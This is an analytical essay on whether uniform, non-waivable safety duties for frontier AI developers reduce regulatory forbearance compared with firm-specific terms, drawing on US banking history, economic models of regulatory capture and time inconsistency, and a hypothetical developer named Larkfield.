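# Uniform and firm-specific safety obligations for frontier AI developers, and how each affects regulatory leniency

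## What forbearance is, and where uniform duties could limit it

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government that wants them to test those models for dangerous abilities, or to guard them against theft, can impose a uniform obligation, a duty worded the same way for every company in a defined class. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, does this for a class defined by training compute and, for the heavier duties, by revenue as well. The government can also set firm-specific terms, which are duties, exemptions or deadlines for one named firm, either negotiated with the firm or imposed by an official's order. The choice matters most when a company falls short and officials must decide whether to enforce the requirement.

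### Forbearance

Regulatory forbearance, or leniency, is a regulator's choice not to apply, or to delay applying, a requirement that a firm has failed to meet. Much of the writing on it concerns banks. In *FDICIA v. Dodd-Frank*, a critique of two US banking statutes, Edwards (2011) defined it in nearly the same way, as a discretionary practice of not applying an existing rule.

Forbearance varies widely in scale. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, described two extremes in its history of the 1980s banking crises (FDIC, 2024). At one extreme, officials let a weak bank operate below the safety standards for a limited time while it raises capital or reduces its risk. At the other, the officials who oversaw savings and loan associations ("thrifts", which mostly made home loans) let a large number of insolvent ones stay open for years. The agency regards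 the limited kind as an ordinary part of supervising troubled banks, and concedes that nobody can test precisely whether officials judged a given case correctly. So calling a decision forbearance doesn't mean it was a bad one.

Forbearance differs from lawful tailoring. If a statute sets lighter duties for small banks, an official who asks less of a small bank is applying the statute. The two are harder to distinguish where the law gives officials discretion. Inspecting a cooperative company less often is tailoring if the company has met its requirements, but overlooking a missed test because the company is usually forthcoming is forbearance.

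A regulator may also leave a rule unapplied because it cannot afford to apply it. In 1984, 687 thrifts, 22 percent of the industry by number, were insolvent on the measure of tangible net worth, and the federal fund that insured their depositors did not have the money to close them all. According to the FDIC, forbearance became a necessity for the thrift regulators rather than a choice, so a strict definition would not count it as forbearance. But inability and leniency are hard to separate in practice. Congress had kept the fund short of money and staff, as Edwards points out, and congressional leaders pressed the regulators to hold off. A regulator's lack of money can therefore result from the leniency of the legislature that funds it. The same ambiguity would arise with an AI regulator that had too few engineers to read the test reports it received.

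Forbearance does not require a bribe either, because the ordinary incentives of a regulator's job can encourage it. Edwards quotes the banking lawyer Richard Carnell, who observed that strict action draws immediate criticism, while leniency is inconspicuous and postpones the unpleasantness. Regulators can also have public-spirited motives. After Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could no longer meet its interest payments, US officials did not require the largest banks to set aside large reserves immediately against loans to developing countries, apparently because doing so might have made some of them count as insolvent. William Seidman, a former chairman of the FDIC, later wrote that regulators had to choose between causing a panic and being lenient, and that they seemed to have chosen well. None of the big banks failed because of those loans.

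### Capture and supervision

Regulatory capture, one possible cause of forbearance, is the bending of regulation away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) think people infer capture from leniency far too readily. Under their test, anyone alleging capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively to bring it about. A lenient decision that suits a company does not by itself meet any part of this test, so capture is much harder to prove than forbearance.

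Material capture works through money and jobs. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists the usual channels besides bribes: an agency may depend on the firms for its funds, the firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid work in the industry. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

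Cultural capture needs no payment. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a review of 39 studies, defines it as social and psychological processes that align officials' beliefs and behaviour with those of the firms and marginalise other viewpoints. Kwak says it arises when officials see industry people as members of their own group, look up to them, or move in the same circles. He describes a 2010 visit to a financial institution by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors, but the man, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." The anecdote is weak evidence, and Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people form their beliefs for many reasons at once.

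Both forms grow with contact between officials and firms, and supervision involves more contact than any other style of regulation. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines it by two elements. Supervisors can get a firm's non-public information without opening an investigation, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at any level. They also have discretion over how to act on what they learn, from giving informal advice to delaying a product launch. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, treat discretion as central to supervision and reject the common view that supervisors merely check whether banks obey the rules. They cite a 1954 Federal Reserve description of supervision that included giving banks counsel and advice. Randal Quarles, formerly the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision,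 objected to this discretionary role. In his view, public power should be general and predictable, and supervision is often neither because it is an arrangement between particular officials and particular banks.

Bennett describes an intensive version for AI companies, in which regulators watch each company continuously and build up expertise about it. Regulators need that expertise to make informed judgements, but acquiring it takes years of the closeness that Kwak worries about. Wills accepts that supervisors can become too deferential, especially where the companies pay far higher salaries than the government.

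### Four points at which leniency can enter

Suppose a law requires every company that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computation to spend ninety days before release testing whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company must send the results to a regulator. Larkfield, an invented developer, has trained such a model and wants to release it after thirty days because a rival is about to launch. An official who wants to help Larkfield could do so in four ways.

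- Scope, or who is covered. The official grants Larkfield a waiver, a decision that releases a firm from a requirement that would otherwise bind it.
- Standard, or what the law requires. The official agrees that in Larkfield's case thirty days of testing will do.
- Finding, or whether there was a breach. The official keeps the ninety-day rule but accepts a file in which projections stand in for the last sixty days of tests, and records the testing as complete.
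- Sanction, or what follows from a breach. The official records the breach and sends a letter of concern, though the law allowed a fine or a halt to the release.

The model goes out after thirty days in every case.

Uniform wording directly limits forbearance on scope and standard. If the law defines the covered class by a general criterion, lets nobody waive the duty and sets a ninety-day test for everyone, the official cannot exempt Larkfield or shorten its test without breaking the law. Uniform wording does not have the same effect on finding and sanction, because it does not make an official read Larkfield's file sceptically or impose the fine once the breach is on record.

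IndyMac, a US savings institution, shows how a regulator can be lenient about the facts at the finding step while leaving the capital requirement unchanged. Kwak recounts that its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let it backdate capital infusions so that it appeared better capitalised than it was and escaped further restrictions.

Uniform rules limit leniency less than they appear to, even over scope and standard. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. There are so few such companies that a drafter could exclude one without naming it by moving a threshold. Officials can also loosen a requirement for everybody. In the 1980s thrift regulators cut the net worth requirement for all thrifts from 5 percent to 3 percent, which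 gave the weakest ones much of what they needed. In 1979 the Comptroller of the Currency, who oversees national banks, reinterpreted the limit on loans to a single borrower so that a foreign government's agencies could, on certain conditions, count as separate borrowers. The new reading was general in form, and it let the big lenders to Latin America keep lending. Uniformity makes such favours harder to grant, because officials have to extend them to firms that nobody meant to help.

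Uniform duties may also affect finding and sanction indirectly. If every developer owes ninety days of tests, a rival that waited ninety days has an obvious complaint when Larkfield ships after thirty, and a court or legislator has a common measure for judging it, which bargained terms don't provide. But this pressure depends on outsiders learning what happened. In banking they often can't because, as Conti-Brown and Vanatta note, the law keeps much of what supervisors do confidential, and people who leak it can go to prison.

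### Uniform against precise

A duty can bind a whole class of firms or a single firm, and its wording can be precise or open-ended. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations, but people discussing rules and discretion often conflate them.

| | Precise | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any bank with a tangible capital ratio of 2 percent or less is "critically undercapitalized" | Every AI developer must manage serious risks "appropriately" |
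| Firm-specific | One named bank may not let its assets exceed a stated sum | A regulator advises one developer to take more care over security |

An open-ended duty can be uniform and still leave officials almost unconstrained. Until the reforms of 1991, US law let the Comptroller close a national bank once satisfied that it was insolvent. The law applied to every national bank, but the Comptroller decided what insolvency meant. For most of the 1980s, the office treated a bank as insolvent only when it had used up both its equity and its reserves against loan losses. In December 1989 it stopped counting the reserves, which let it close failing banks sooner under the same statute. The FDIC's history suggests that the Comptroller could presumably have adopted a more flexible standard years earlier.

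The cap on a named bank is the reverse case. Officials use a lot of discretion in choosing the bank and the figure but very little afterwards, because anyone with the balance sheet can see whether the bank has exceeded the cap.

The difference between uniform and precise rules matters when interpreting the evidence from banking. Prompt corrective action, the 1991 US rule that requires supervisors to take set steps when a bank's capital falls below fixed thresholds, is both uniform and precise. If regulators forbore less after it came in, that may be because the thresholds were fixed rather than because they applied to all banks. A law that tells all AI developers to manage risk appropriately is uniform but not precise, so it may not reduce forbearance in the same way.

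### The question for frontier AI

Three features of the industry make leniency toward individual firms a real concern. First, there are few firms. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer version of Wills's argument, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples, and officials who deal with so few companies will come to know each one well. Second, the firms understand their models better than any government does, so an official who wants to know whether a test was adequate may have to ask the company that ran it. Third, governments want these companies to succeed because they expect innovation and growth from them, which gives governments a reason to avoid strict decisions. The same features also make discretion attractive, because nobody can yet specify with confidence what an adequate test is.

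The claim at issue is that a regulator that applies the same written safety duties to every frontier developer, and cannot waive them, will excuse or postpone fewer shortfalls by particular developers than one that settles the duties developer by developer. The comparison assumes that both regulators have equal staff, equal access to the developers, and equally precise duties to enforce.

A shortfall has to mean a gap between what a developer does and a standard common to both regimes, such as Larkfield's ninety days. An undemanding agreement then counts as leniency even if the developer fully complies with it. Without a common standard, the second regulator could avoid any shortfalls by requiring nothing.

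The claim is false if the first regulator excuses just as many shortfalls because its officials overlook or decline to punish breaches of duties they cannot waive. It is also false if uniform duties are associated with less leniency only where they are also more precise than firm-specific duties.

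## Formal models of when to tie a regulator's hands

Economists have built many models of an official who finds that a bank is failing and must decide whether to close it. Leniency in these models usually means letting the bank stay open. Economists use them to work out when the public is better off if the official has no choice. Few of the models directly compare uniform duties with firm-specific terms. Either a uniform duty that nobody may waive or a fixed deadline for one named firm can remove the official's choice, so an argument for removing it is not necessarily an argument for uniformity.

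### Why officials break promises to be strict

An official can sincerely plan to be strict and still have good reason to relent later. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out.

Larkfield again has ninety days of tests to run but wants to release its model after thirty. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model is worth 8 to the public and that releasing it without the full tests brings an expected harm of 5, which the tests would have removed. The regulator's only sanction is a permanent ban on the model, and Larkfield would rather wait than be banned. The regulator announces that it will ban any model released without the full tests.

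If Larkfield has already skipped the tests, a ban leaves the public with 0 and a release leaves it with 3, so a regulator that cares only about the public allows the release. Larkfield can work this out in advance, so it skips the tests and the public gets 3. If the regulator had been unable to relent, Larkfield would have finished the tests and the public would have had 8. The regulator therefore does better without the option to relent, even though nobody in this example is corrupt or careless.

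*Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* (Kahn and Santos, 2015) models the same problem for banks. In a crisis, regulators who cannot commit themselves forbear by putting capital into banks rather than closing them, because closing banks harms society. As a result, banks carry too much debt.

The severity of the trap depends on which sanctions the regulator can use. Larkfield escaped punishment because the only available sanction would have hurt the public more than the breach did. A fine does the public very little harm, so the threat of one is easier to believe. A threat to hold the model back for the missing sixty days would also be credible, since the public would lose only sixty days' use of it. Agur (2021), in *Politically Robust Financial Regulation*, traces time inconsistency to an incomplete set of policy instruments. An AI regulator with a good range of moderate penalties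 therefore has less need to tie its own hands than one that can only ban or permit a model.

Uniformity may itself add some credibility. If five developers owe the same ninety days and the regulator excuses Larkfield, the other four will expect the same leniency. A regulator that thinks ahead will therefore consider their future shortfalls before excusing Larkfield. Separate agreements weaken this effect, because each rival can suppose that Larkfield had special terms. The effect disappears if the rivals never learn that Larkfield was excused.

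But more credibility is not always better. In Agur's model, taxpayers guarantee a bank's deposits. The public cannot see the bank's condition, but it punishes the government if it learns that the bank is insolvent. So the government is tempted to hide an insolvency by letting the bank keep valuing its assets at historical cost. That gives the bank time to gamble for resurrection by putting more money into a failed project in the hope that it recovers. The gamble succeeds less than half the time and loses money on average.

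In Agur's model, the government sets the accounting rule before the bank picks its project, and with some probability it can reset the rule once the bank is in trouble. The higher that probability, the less credible the original rule is. A more credible rule gives the government more influence over how much risk the bank takes. But a government that doesn't trust itself to keep the rule may set a stricter one at the start to bind itself, and it loses this motive as its rules become more credible. Agur finds that more credibility can make policy either stricter or more lenient, and sometimes leaves the public worse off. If AI legislation works similarly, a legislature that expects its statute to be hard to waive might write a more lenient one.

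### Officials with interests of their own

Laffont and Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), drop the Larkfield story's assumption that the regulator wants only what is good for the public, and treat capture as a problem of hidden information. In their model, a legislature sets terms for a firm whose true costs it cannot see, and relies on an agency that sometimes can. The firm gains if the agency keeps quiet, so it has a reason to reward the agency for doing so.

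In a hypothetical example, a firm can do a job for 60, but the legislature thinks it costs 100 and pays a fixed price of 100. The firm keeps 40, so it would give up any amount below 40 to stop the agency from reporting the true cost. The legislature could reward the agency for reporting, or it could reduce the firm's gain from concealment. If it reimburses whatever the firm spends, the firm gains nothing from concealment but has no reason to economise. If it pays the firm's cost plus a quarter of any saving below 100, the gain falls to 10 and the firm still has some reason to keep costs down. Laffont and Tirole find that the threat of capture pushes the legislature to reduce interest groups' stakes in the agency's decisions, even though this weakens the firm's incentives to cut costs.

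Limiting an agency's powers can serve the same purpose. *The politics of government decision making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989), a companion paper on regulatory institutions, shows that restricting regulators' instruments or scope changes their incentive to side with interest groups. Whether a narrower mandate is better depends on how much waste collusion causes and how effective outside watchdogs are.

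This supports removing an official's discretion over scope and standard, because an official who cannot grant waivers cannot trade one for a favour. But the agency in the 1991 model helps the firm by withholding what it has learned, which is leniency in establishing the facts, and a uniform duty does not prevent that. The temptation may even grow if the law attaches a heavy automatic penalty to every recorded breach, because keeping a breach off the record is then worth more to the firm than it was when officials could waive the penalty afterwards. So a legislature that fixes the sanction also needs some independent check on the facts. Laffont and Tirole also find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, which is worrying because AI developers understand their products far better than any government does.

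Boot and Thakor, in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), model a regulator who wants to look competent rather than to gain favours from banks. Closing a bank suggests to outsiders that the regulator monitored it badly, so the regulator delays closures that would benefit the public. Morrison and White, in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (2013), point out that this concern for reputation is purely selfish, so forbearance is never the best policy in Boot and Thakor's model.

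There is a good case for tying the hands of a regulator like this, because delay benefits only the regulator. An AI official could easily be in the same position. Someone who approved Larkfield's test plan in the spring would be embarrassed to find in the autumn that it was inadequate. The embarrassment is probably worse if the official negotiated the plan personally than if a statute prescribed it for every developer, which slightly favours uniform duties.

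### When leniency is the better policy

Public-spirited regulators can also have sound reasons to forbear. In *Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (2005; final journal version 2007), Kocherlakota and Shim work out when they do. Entrepreneurs in their model borrow from banks, put up collateral and invest in long projects. An entrepreneur can walk off with the project at any time but then loses the collateral, so a bank can never recover more than the collateral is worth to the borrower. Depositors can also withdraw their money. The value of the collateral changes for reasons unrelated to the projects.

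The paper's example is a restaurant loan secured on the owner's house. A fall in land prices makes the loan harder to collect but does not make the restaurant any less viable. Liquidating the loan would destroy a worthwhile business, so it is better for taxpayers to cover the depositors' losses and for the restaurant to stay open.

Taxpayers will agree to this only if the insurance premiums they collect in good times make up for what they pay out in bad times. Per unit deposited, the condition is

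$$E[\min(P, C)] \ge 1$$

where $P$ is the project's final payoff and $C$ is what the collateral is worth to the borrower. Suppose, as an invented case, that a bank can collect 1.2 if the collateral holds its value and 0.5 if it collapses. The average is at least 1 as long as the chance of a collapse is no more than two in seven, or about 29 percent. Up to that point the premiums pay for full insurance and the regulator should never liquidate, even after a collapse.

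Beyond that point the regulator has to liquidate in some circumstances, and Kocherlakota and Shim solve a special case to find out when. If the funds fall only slightly short, the regulator should liquidate only if the collapse comes in the final period, when the project has no growth left to lose. If a collapse was very likely from the start, it should liquidate as soon as one happens. Two regulators might therefore rightly treat identical failing banks differently because failure was more likely from the start in one case than in the other.

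The paper applies this to Japan, where critics blamed officials in the 1990s for guaranteeing deposits and refusing to close weak banks. It suggests that both policies may have been optimal given what was known before land prices collapsed. The model allows that possibility but cannot establish it, because the answer depends on how likely the collapse had looked.

Kocherlakota and Shim leave out moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Nobody in their model can make a collapse more likely, so the prospect of leniency makes nobody careless. They contrast it with Shim's 2004 model, in which a banker's hidden effort affects the bank's returns. In that model, the regulator should always act promptly, but its action should include some chance of a rescue. The right response therefore depends on the kind of shock. A developer that misses a test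 deadline because an earthquake destroyed its data centre resembles the first case, while Larkfield, which chose to release early, is in the second.

The forbearance that Kocherlakota and Shim defend is also planned, because depositors and taxpayers agree in advance on the events in which the bank will stay open. A uniform statute can do the same by including an exception for unlikely events outside a company's control. Their result is thus a better argument for rules with exceptions than for letting an official decide when the event occurs.

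Morrison and White defend letting a regulator decide case by case, and in secret. In their model, the regulator licenses banks and later audits them. A good regulator is more likely than a bad one to license sound banks, but nobody knows which kind this regulator is. Depositors have no insurance and cannot assess a bank themselves, so they rely on the regulator's reputation. The regulator oversees two banks that have no other connection, and an audit reveals that the first is unsound. Closing it would recover more money than leaving it open, but depositors would learn from the closure that the regulator had licensed an unsound bank.

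The damage can be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that good regulators pick sound banks 80 percent of the time and bad regulators 50 percent, and that both are about equally good at spotting an unsound bank later. Depositors initially think there is a 60 percent chance that their regulator is good. When the regulator closes one bank, their estimate drops to about 38 percent. If that is too low for depositors, they abandon the second bank, although nothing about it has changed.

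Depositors also leave too soon from society's point of view, because they ignore the part of a bank's value that bankers keep. The regulator therefore keeps quiet and forbears when the second bank's survival would be worth more than closing the first bank would save. This applies only to regulators with a middling reputation, because one that depositors trust completely can close the bank without starting a panic, and one that they rightly distrust is so poor at choosing banks that the system is not worth saving.

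If the law makes the regulator publish its audits, forbearance no longer protects anything. But publication also makes depositors more willing to put money in, because they know the regulator will have to close unsound banks. Where the regulator's reputation is weak, this can decide whether they deposit at all. Morrison and White conclude that weak regulators should have very limited discretion and middling ones should be allowed to keep audits secret. A new AI regulator with few engineers and no record would probably start near the weak end, where openness is better according to the model.

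They support their account with the case of the British bank Northern Rock, whose depositors ran in 2007 when the Bank of England announced emergency funding for it. Two larger banks, HBOS and RBS, received secret support and had no such run. But the three banks differed in many other ways, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of secrecy. The analogy with AI is also loose, because a developer's customers cannot make it fail in a day by demanding their money back.

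Two other points from Morrison and White apply better to frontier AI. In their model, the first bank's failure spreads because both banks have the same regulator or the same rules, so common regulation has a drawback that separate regimes avoid. If every frontier model passes the same test and one then causes a disaster, the public has reason to doubt all the others, and officials have reason to play the disaster down. Morrison and White also expect regulators to be softest on firms they have supervised for a long time, because those firms' failures would reflect worst on the regulator, a pattern they call "too old to fail". They suggest letting one body license and audit while another decides on closure, which would reduce forbearance without requiring any uniform rule.

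Strict triggers can also backfire because people anticipate them. *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* (Schilling, 2018) models a regulator that steps in once withdrawals reach a certain volume. The fewer withdrawals the regulator tolerates, the more often depositors run on the bank, because they want to withdraw their money before the regulator acts.

### A worked example

A simple example can express the models' reasons for and against discretion in the same units. A safety measure is worth 20 to the public at each of two firms, and it costs 10 at firm A and 24 at firm B.

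A uniform duty makes both firms adopt the measure. The public gains 40 and the firms spend 34, for a net gain of 6. An honest regulator who decides firm by firm requires the measure only from firm A, for a net gain of 10. The uniform duty yields 4 less because the measure costs firm B 4 more than the public gains from it.

Now suppose that the firm-by-firm regulator wrongly excuses A with probability $q$. The expected yield is then $10(1-q)$, so the public would prefer the wasteful uniform duty, which yields 6, only if $q$ exceeded 0.4. If officials fail to enforce the uniform duty against both firms with probability $r$, its expected yield also falls, to $6(1-r)$.

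| Chance of wrongly excusing A ($q$) | Chance that the uniform duty goes unenforced ($r$) | Yield, firm by firm | Yield, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 4.8 |

At $q = 0.5$ the uniform duty wins only if $r$ is less than one in six.

In the bottom row, the uniform regime is far less lenient than the firm-by-firm regulator but leaves the public slightly worse off. If every firm that goes without the measure counts as a shortfall, the firm-by-firm regulator excuses 1.5 shortfalls on average (B every time and A half the time), and the uniform regime excuses 0.4. The public does worse under the uniform regime because excusing B was the right decision. Uniform duties could therefore reduce leniency even in a case where they are a bad idea.

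The outcome depends heavily on how much the firms differ. If the measure cost B 18, it would be worth having at both firms, so a uniform duty would waste nothing, and even a small chance of favouritism toward A would make uniformity the better choice. If it cost B 30, the uniform duty would yield no net benefit. Frontier developers look fairly alike for some duties, such as testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge, which is much the same job at each of them. They differ more for others, such as monitoring how people use a model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but a company that publishes the model for anyone to download mostly cannot.

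The example also assumes that enforcement of the uniform duty fails for both firms together. If officials instead enforce it against B and quietly let A off, the only firm to adopt the measure is the one where it costs more than it is worth. The yield is then minus 4, which is worse than having no duty and the worst result of any arrangement in the example.

### Who lobbies for what

So far $q$ and $r$ have been arbitrary, but lobbying gives a reason to expect $q$ to be larger. A firm that obtains a private concession keeps the whole gain, including the advantage over rivals who still have to comply, whereas weakening the general rule benefits every competitor and gives the firm no advantage over them. Each firm would therefore like to free-ride by letting others pay for the campaign against the general rule, and if they all wait, there is no campaign. Under a uniform duty that nobody may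 waive, firms can lobby only to weaken the rule for everyone.

The protection that free-riding offers depends heavily on the number of firms. Suppose a campaign to weaken the rule costs 12 and success would be worth 30 to the whole industry. In an industry of 500 equal firms, each would gain 0.06, so more than 200 would have to contribute before the contributors made a net gain. In an industry of five, each would gain 6, and three firms could share the cost at 4 each. Those three would also find it hard to free-ride, since a campaign that needs three contributors may collapse if one drops out. A single company with more than 12 at stake would pay for the whole campaign itself. There are only about five leading frontier developers, and they can coordinate through a trade association or a few phone calls, so free-riding offers weak protection here.

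Firms sometimes lobby for stricter rules. In the worked example, the measure costs A 10 and B 24, so A might support it to put B at a disadvantage, particularly if B would then cut back or leave the market. Economists call this tactic raising rivals' costs. It leads to a stricter uniform rule rather than forbearance, but the public still bears the waste at B.

In a subtler version, developer A persuades the legislature to require every developer to follow the exact procedure A already uses. The rule is worded generally and officials waive nothing, but it is easy for A to meet and harder for its rivals. A developer's public support for a uniform safety duty is therefore poor evidence about whether the duty serves the public.

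### When every firm falls short at once

A uniform duty can also fail because too many firms breach it together. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, model this with two banks, each of which lends to one of two industries. One bank may fail while the other survives if they choose different industries, but they survive or fail together if they choose the same one.

When one bank fails, the regulator can sell it to the surviving bank, which will run it well, and use the proceeds to help pay the insured depositors. When both fail, the only buyers are outsiders, who run banks less well. The regulator must then choose between selling to them and rescuing both banks with public money. It rescues the banks if the value lost by selling to outsiders is greater than the fiscal cost of forgoing the sale proceeds.

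An invented example fits their assumptions. A bank is worth 1 if its owners keep it and 0.6 if outsiders buy it, so a sale to outsiders wastes 0.4. Each unit the government must raise in a hurry costs society an extra 0.2, so giving up a sale price of 0.6 costs 0.12. The regulator rescues both banks, and it is right to do so at that moment because 0.12 is less than 0.4.

The banks can foresee this when they choose their industries. A bank that survives alone buys its rival for 0.6 and makes it worth 1, a gain of 0.4. If both fail, each is rescued and keeps a business worth 1, less the share the regulator takes in return. The regulator would have to take more than 60 percent to make failing together unattractive. But owners with too small a stake stop running the bank properly, and if they need to keep at least half, the regulator cannot take enough. So both banks choose the same industry,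 and joint failures become more common. A promise never to rescue would prevent this if the banks believed it, but nobody would, for the same reason that Larkfield did not believe in the ban.

Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have a stronger incentive to resemble other banks. A large bank prefers to differ from a small one, because it can then buy the small bank cheaply if it fails, while the small bank gains most by failing at the same time as the large one. They cite a 1987 study by Jain and Gupta, which found that regional US banks followed 24 large banks in lending to less-developed countries before the 1982 debt crisis. That fits the theory, but small banks may also have copied large ones because they thought the large ones knew more. Brown and Dinç have since tested the "too many to fail" idea directly on bank failures.

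The reasoning applies fairly easily to AI developers, though Acharya and Yorulmazer do not discuss them. If a regulator halts Larkfield's release, Larkfield's customers can use a rival's model and the public loses little. If all five developers have skipped the same tests, halting them all leaves customers with no alternative, and the regulator will be under great pressure to accept thirty days after all. A developer that expects this has less to fear from skipping the tests if its rivals skip them too.

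Uniform duties may make such a situation more likely, because they give every company the same deadline. Under separate agreements with different dates, the regulator would face the shortfalls one at a time, when it can still be strict. However, a developer in breach is not insolvent, so the regulator can fine all five and let them keep operating while they finish the tests. Bank regulators facing many insolvent banks have no penalty that does so little damage. If the AI regulator is unwilling to impose fines, the most likely outcome is an extension for everybody, much like the lower net worth requirement that US thrift regulators gave the whole industry in the 1980s.

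## The record of delayed bank closures and of fixed triggers

The lower net worth requirement was one of several concessions that kept hundreds of insolvent thrifts open in the 1980s. In 1991 Congress responded by fixing in advance what regulators must do when a bank runs short of capital. The years before and after show what can happen when a legislature reduces a regulator's discretion. They are weaker evidence about the effect of uniform rules, because the capital requirement already applied to every thrift in the 1980s.

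### How regulators kept insolvent thrifts open

Thrifts made fixed-rate mortgages lasting decades, using money that depositors could withdraw at short notice. When interest rates rose around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their mortgages, and their net worth (assets minus debts) ran out.

Besides cutting the required net worth, regulators changed how thrifts calculated it. According to Edwards, they let thrifts spread losses on assets over several years instead of recording them immediately. They also let thrifts subtract some short-term debts from their assets, which made the same net worth look larger relative to assets.

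Suppose a thrift has assets of $100 million and a net worth of $4 million, and it sells some mortgages for $5 million less than their book value. Under ordinary accounting, it is now insolvent by $1 million. If it may spread the loss over ten years, it records only $0.5 million in the first year and reports a net worth of $3.5 million. That is enough to meet the new 3 percent requirement, though it would have failed the old one of 5 percent.

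The accounting changes also took away the regulators' power to close such a thrift, because they could close one only when it was insolvent under the regulatory accounting rules. The regulators had written those rules themselves and broke no statute. The Congressional Budget Office observed that they had read the law as liberally as possible to avoid closing insolvent institutions, and estimated that the delay cost $66 billion.

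Like the lower net worth requirement, the accounting concessions were general in form, so uniform wording did not prevent them.

Edward Kane, an economist who wrote a 1989 book on the crisis, blamed the regulators' career incentives. As Edwards summarises his argument, an official who leaves a senior post without a scandal can expect a better-paid job, and so has a reason to keep failures hidden until someone else is in charge. Congress was also partly to blame because it sometimes passed laws that required forbearance.

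Regulators had some reason to wait, since lower interest rates and deregulation would take time to help the thrifts, and closing an institution is expensive. Studies that Edwards cites put the direct costs of receivership, in which the government takes control of a failed bank to sell it or wind it up, at about 10 percent of the bank's assets. But waiting saves money only if officials can tell which institutions will recover. The FDIC thought it could, and its programme let 301 banks, mostly lenders to farmers and energy companies, operate for a time with too little capital. A year after leaving the programme, 201 of them were still independent. Several scholars, however, have concluded that regulators were bad at predicting which institutions would survive.

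The delay may have hurt the wider economy as well. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares US states where regulators were lenient with distressed banks to different degrees. Because a state's economy could affect how lenient its regulators were, the paper uses differences in leniency that trace back to the spread of a particular type of bank charter in the 1800s. States with more leniency had more lending and property activity at first, then larger falls in credit, property and output after the leniency ended in 1989. The estimates imply that stricter policy could have avoided the recession of 1990–91, but this is a very large claim to base on a single historical source of variation.

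Ordinary banks received lenient treatment too. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Regulators could choose from a wide range of enforcement actions but preferred to work with banks informally. In about half of the cases, capital did not improve or the underlying problems remained. GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. It proposed "tripwires" that would require regulators to act when banks engaged in specific unsafe practices.

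### Prompt corrective action

Later in 1991 Congress adopted the tripwire idea, but it attached the most detailed requirements to capital rather than to unsafe practices. Prompt corrective action sorts every insured bank into five categories, and the required response gets stricter as capital falls.

Regulators measure a bank's capital with three ratios. The leverage ratio divides core capital, mostly shareholders' equity, by total assets. The two risk-based ratios give safer assets less weight in that total. One counts only core ("Tier 1") capital, and the other adds items such as loan-loss reserves. A bank must meet the thresholds for all three ratios to stay in either of the top two categories. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the thresholds below, which were in force that year. Edwards describes most of the consequences.

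| Category | Total risk-based | Tier 1 risk-based | Leverage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more (3% for some top-rated banks) | Regulators can restrict deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
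| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | The regulator must make the bank raise capital or merge, and limit the interest it pays on deposits, unless it decides to make an exception |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | The regulator must put the bank into receivership within 90 days, with exceptions |

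The rule leaves officials more freedom than it is reputed to. Edwards counts only two restrictions that apply without a regulator's decision: a bank may not pay dividends, or fees to its managers, if the payment would leave it undercapitalised. Some other measures, such as making a bank sell a subsidiary, are optional. The rest are presumptive, meaning the regulator must act unless it justifies an exception.

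Even the 90-day limit allows exceptions. The bank's main regulator may take another course, such as keeping the bank open, if the FDIC agrees. The regulator must document why that would better serve the rule's purpose, which is to resolve the bank's problems at the lowest long-term cost to the insurance fund. After 270 days the bank must go into receivership unless both agencies certify that it is viable and not expected to fail.

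Harrow Bank, an invented example, starts with assets of $1,000 million and equity of $60 million. It then takes a series of losses on property loans. For simplicity, all its equity is tangible, and its risk-based ratios never put it in a lower category than its leverage ratio does.

| Losses so far ($m) | Equity ($m) | Assets ($m) | Ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1,000 | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
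| 15 | 45 | 985 | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| 25 | 35 | 975 | 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| 35 | 25 | 965 | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 45 | 15 | 955 | 1.6% | Critically undercapitalised |

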